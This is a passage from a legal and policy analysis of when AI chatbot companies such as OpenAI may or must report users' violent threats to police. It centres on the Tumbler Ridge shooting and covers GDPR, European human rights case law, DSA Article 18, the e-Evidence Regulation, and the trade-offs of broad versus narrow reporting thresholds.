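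Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* said it was unclear whether the changes would apply outside Canada. The policy OpenAI published on 28 April names no country. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages of review. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, and a small number of cases are investigated further using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

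British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Its attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat records. Victims and their families have brought similar claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

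No court has tested these allegations. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes further allegations, published in November, about what the conversations contained. If these further allegations are accurate, the chatbot's answers were also a safety failure, separate from the decision not to call the police.

### Whether longer storage would have helped

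Tumbler Ridge gives limited support to the case for long retention periods. OpenAI detected the first account, and people reviewed it about eight months before the attack. The dispute is about what the company should have done with what it knew, and storing every other user's conversations for longer would not have changed that decision.

The second account is better evidence for keeping some data. OpenAI evidently still had a record of the ban in February 2026, since it could connect the shooter's name with the banned account. But it did not link the two accounts in time for it to matter. O'Leary did not explain why, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it lacked the data or had it and missed the connection.

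Old conversations can also become useful if a company changes its criteria. If OpenAI had gone back before February and reviewed its recent bans for violence under the looser rules, it might have reported this user in time. That would justify keeping the conversations of people whom a reviewer had banned for violence, who are a tiny share of all users.

### Whether a company may volunteer a report

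In Europe, OpenAI would have needed a legal ground under the GDPR to report the account. *Meta Platforms* seems to rule out legitimate interests as a ground for sharing information with the police to fight crime. But recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory introduction, treats reporting possible crimes or threats to public security "in individual cases" as a legitimate interest.

The Meta ruling and the recital can be reconciled, because Meta had argued for collecting data about its users generally, while the recital concerns a particular crime or threat that a company has come across. On this reading, OpenAI may warn the police about one user who seems to be preparing an attack, but may not send them a regular feed of flagged conversations. The GDPR's vital interests ground, which covers other people's lives as well as the user's, would also fit a warning about a specific danger.

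The law is less clear when conversations contain health data. Conversations about violence often reveal a user's mental illness, and the GDPR's exception for using health data to protect someone's life applies only if the user is physically or legally unable to consent. A user planning an attack usually could consent but would refuse. A regulator is very unlikely to fine a company for a warning that prevented a shooting, but companies should not have to rely on that when a national law could settle the question.

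Necessity also limits how much the company may send. The police need only the alarming passages, an explanation of why they are alarming and enough information to find the user. If the user's other conversations, such as two years of chats about a divorce, later turn out to matter, an investigator can ask a judge for them.

No judge reviews a voluntary report beforehand, and the user usually won't know about it in time to object, so the company's own procedure is the main safeguard.

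### The state's duty to protect life

A rule that made companies slow to report threats could lead to deaths, and European human rights law protects life as well as privacy. The leading case is *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman. After a series of worrying incidents, he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed the boy's father. The family complained that the police had failed to stop him.

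The Strasbourg Court held that a state can violate the right to life by failing to protect someone from a criminal. The family had to show that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person, and that they had failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The Court found no violation of the right to life, because the police had not known enough at any decisive stage.

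Under the "ought to have known" standard, the police cannot ignore warnings they already have, but a state does not have to collect information about everyone in case it reveals a danger. The Court said that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and that the police must respect people's other rights, including privacy, while preventing crime. A government could therefore cite *Osman* to defend acting on a specific warning, but not to show that it must store all conversations.

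A later case is closer to Tumbler Ridge. In 2008 a student in Kauhajoki, Finland, posted videos of himself firing a gun. A police officer interviewed him the day before he killed ten people at his college, but let him keep his gun. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the Strasbourg Court found that the police could not have known of a real and immediate risk to identified people. It still found a violation of the right to life, because taking away the gun would have been a reasonable precaution and interfered little with the student's rights. The decision suggests that the police can sometimes act usefully on a warning without proof that an attack is imminent.

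Neither case obliges OpenAI to report anyone, because the duty in *Osman* depends on the knowledge and powers of public authorities. The police do not normally gain that knowledge from a warning that a company keeps to itself. Canada is not bound by the Convention, so these cases can only suggest how a European court might assess similar facts.

A state may have to pass laws that let the police obtain such information. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), an unknown person placed a sexual advertisement on a dating website in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with a link to his picture, and a man then contacted the boy. The internet provider cited confidentiality and refused to identify the person who placed the advertisement, and Finnish law did not let the courts order it to do so for that offence.

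The Strasbourg Court found that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life. It reasoned that confidentiality is important but must sometimes give way to preventing crime and protecting others, and that the legislature should have provided a way to reconcile these interests. The Court faulted the gap in Finnish law, not the provider that had followed it. *K.U.* supports court orders for information about a specific incident. It also offers some support for limited storage, since an order is useless if the provider has already deleted the identifying data. However, the Court did not require Finland to make providers keep everyone's messages.

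### The EU's duty to report threats

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, requires a hosting provider to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The provider must send "all relevant information available". If it can't tell which member state is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

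Article 18 appears to set a lower threshold than OpenAI does. It requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely, while OpenAI looks for an imminent and credible risk. If the article applied to a case like Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI could not defend not alerting the police merely by showing that the user had named no date or target. It could still argue that violent fantasies alone do not make a crime likely.

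Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to report threats they become aware of, but not to search for them. The Act rules out a general duty to monitor what users store, and its recitals state that Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A company therefore needs a separate justification for running a classifier on every chat or keeping the scores.

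It is unclear when a company becomes aware of a threat. A reviewer who has read one is aware of it, but the company may not be aware of one that a classifier has flagged and no person has seen. BSA (2026), a software industry group, told the European Commission that companies need clearer guidance on what triggers the duty and which offences it covers. The Commission had asked about practical problems and the offences covered by national law, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026). Some authorities already have reporting channels. For example, Germany's federal criminal police office, the BKA, runs a central portal for these notices.

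Vague wording matters because Article 18 limits privacy and so has to pass the Charter test. Its aim is important, and it concerns particular suspicions rather than the whole population. But if companies cannot tell what they must report, users cannot foresee what will be reported either. A court could interpret the article narrowly instead of declaring it invalid.

### Whether a chatbot is a hosting service

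Article 18 applies only to hosting services, which store information provided by a user at that user's request. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT qualifies because people provide the prompts and expect to return to them. They consider this even clearer for custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot to which users add their own instructions and files. They also report the opposing view of Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that users request information from such models but hardly provide it, since the model writes the text.

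The argument that the model writes the text is stronger for ChatGPT's answers than for a threat that a user typed. Whether OpenAI stores that threat at the user's request probably depends on whether the chat is saved or temporary. It keeps a saved chat so that the user can return to it, but if it keeps a copy of a temporary chat for 30 days for safety, it does so for its own purposes. Article 18 might therefore cover a threat in a saved chat but not the same threat in a temporary one, which would be odd for a rule meant to protect lives.

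The Commission has not resolved this question. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties by January 2027, including assessing risks to public security and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that the status of the chat function remains open. A search engine is not automatically a hosting service, so the designation alone does not make Article 18 apply.

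OpenAI already includes the ordinary chat interface in its reporting under the Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also describes how the company handles notices of illegal content, a procedure the Act requires of hosting services. This suggests that OpenAI accepts hosting duties for at least some of its products, but the letter covers several products together and does not identify which are hosting services. Until a court or the Commission decides the question, a cautious provider would assume that Article 18 covers saved chats.

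### Demands for stored conversations

An investigator who already suspects someone can demand that person's data from a company. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, lets an authority in one of these states send an order directly to a provider's establishment or representative in another. A French judge investigating a poisoning could send an order to OpenAI's Irish subsidiary without first asking an Irish court.

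The rules are stricter for more revealing data. A prosecutor can order a provider to hand over the name behind an account, or data needed only to identify the user, for any crime. For conversations and most traffic data, a judge or court must issue or approve the order, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Certain offences, such as those involving terrorism or child sexual abuse, are exempt from this minimum. A risk score does more than identify a user, so it would probably need a judge's approval too.

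A company normally has ten days to respond to an order, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life. An authority can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. The company therefore has less reason to send the police a user's whole history with a voluntary report. The company can send the threatening passages and preserve the rest while an investigator seeks an order.

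Storing users' data brings a chatbot under the regulation only if storage is a defining component of the service, which raises nearly the same question as the definition of hosting. The regulation is also limited to criminal proceedings, so an officer who is worried about someone but has no crime to investigate must rely on national law.

The judge's role reflects earlier rulings of the Court of Justice. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), Estonian investigators had obtained a woman's phone records with approval from the prosecutor's office, and she was convicted of several thefts and other offences. The Court held that a court or independent body must normally review access to such records in advance, and that a prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later argue the case in court is not independent. In 2022, the Court held in a case brought by an Irishman convicted of murder that a police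 officer could not carry out the review either.

Those cases concerned the records of telephone companies. *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024) concerned everything on a mobile phone, which is closer to a chat history. Austrian officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, seized the recipient's phone and tried to unlock it without approval from a judge or prosecutor. The Court did not restrict such searches to serious crime, but it required prior review by a court or independent body except in duly justified urgent cases. It based the ruling on the directive on police data, read in light of the Charter, rather than on the ePrivacy Directive, so the reasoning should extend more easily to police who want someone's chatbot history.

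Prior review makes access to stored conversations easier to justify, but it does not justify storing them. The e-Evidence Regulation covers only data that a provider already holds and does not require it to keep any. Investigators can therefore request up to two years of flagged text from a company that stores it for that long, but almost nothing from one with zero data retention.

Government requests for AI conversations are becoming more common. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Content requests roughly doubled and emergency requests roughly tripled from one half-year to the next, though both numbers are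 small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### A narrow or a broad threshold for reports

Companies that volunteer reports must decide how much evidence to require. A narrow threshold might require a credible plan with a target and a date, while a broad one might cover anyone who repeatedly describes violence. OpenAI's current criteria fall between the two because they still require an imminent and credible risk but do not require the user to spell out the plan.

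A broad threshold would catch some attackers whom a narrow one misses, and Tumbler Ridge may be an example. The harm it does depends on how many other people it catches. Suppose a narrow threshold produces 200 reports a year, 20 of them about real planned attacks, and a broad one produces 5,000, 30 of them about real planned attacks. The extra 4,800 reports reveal ten more planned attacks. If the police can stop half of those, the broad threshold prevents five more attacks and produces 4,790 more mistaken reports.

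These numbers are invented. Preventing five shootings would probably justify thousands of discreet inquiries, but it might not justify thousands of visits by armed officers to people in crisis, some of whom could be hurt. Mistaken reports also take police time away from accurate ones. Human review reduces a classifier's false alarms, but even a good reviewer cannot reliably tell from text alone who will act.

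The hardest harm to measure is deterring people from speaking openly. In *Z v. Finland* (1997), the Strasbourg Court warned that people may avoid seeking medical help if they can't trust that their health information will stay confidential. People tell chatbots similar things, although a chatbot isn't a doctor. Suppose the broad threshold led 100,000 people to stop discussing their violent thoughts, and one in 20,000 of them would otherwise have been persuaded not to attack anyone. The five additional attacks would cancel the benefit in the example.

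Research on therapists suggests that this risk is real. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared US states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn others about dangerous patients increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have kept silent, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous. The estimate is weak evidence about chatbots, because it comes from a single study of state homicide rates and a 5% effect seems large for a rule that concerns so few patients. But it shows why a company cannot assume that more reports will save more lives.

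The case for confidentiality is stronger when users threaten only themselves. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Its April 2026 policy still reserves police reports for harm to others. For people in distress, the policy describes other help, such as crisis lines and, in rare cases, notifying a teenager's parents. The nurse can therefore discuss her own depression with less fear of a police visit, although some attackers are also suicidal.

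Most of the evidence needed to choose a threshold is missing. OpenAI publishes the number of reports it sends to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, which was 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Its transparency page has no figure for reports about threats of violence. The company also hasn't published how many of those reports led the police to a real danger, how many concerned harmless people, or whether users became less willing to ask for help after it announced its policy.

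Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies disclose their thresholds for reporting people in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, as GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group, objects in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor users more and report too many of them.

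That objection applies to Article 18 as well. If a company risks a fine for missing a threat but nothing for reporting a harmless user, it will choose the broader threshold whatever the evidence shows. Regulators could counter this by also penalising careless reports and requiring companies to record their reasons for every report.
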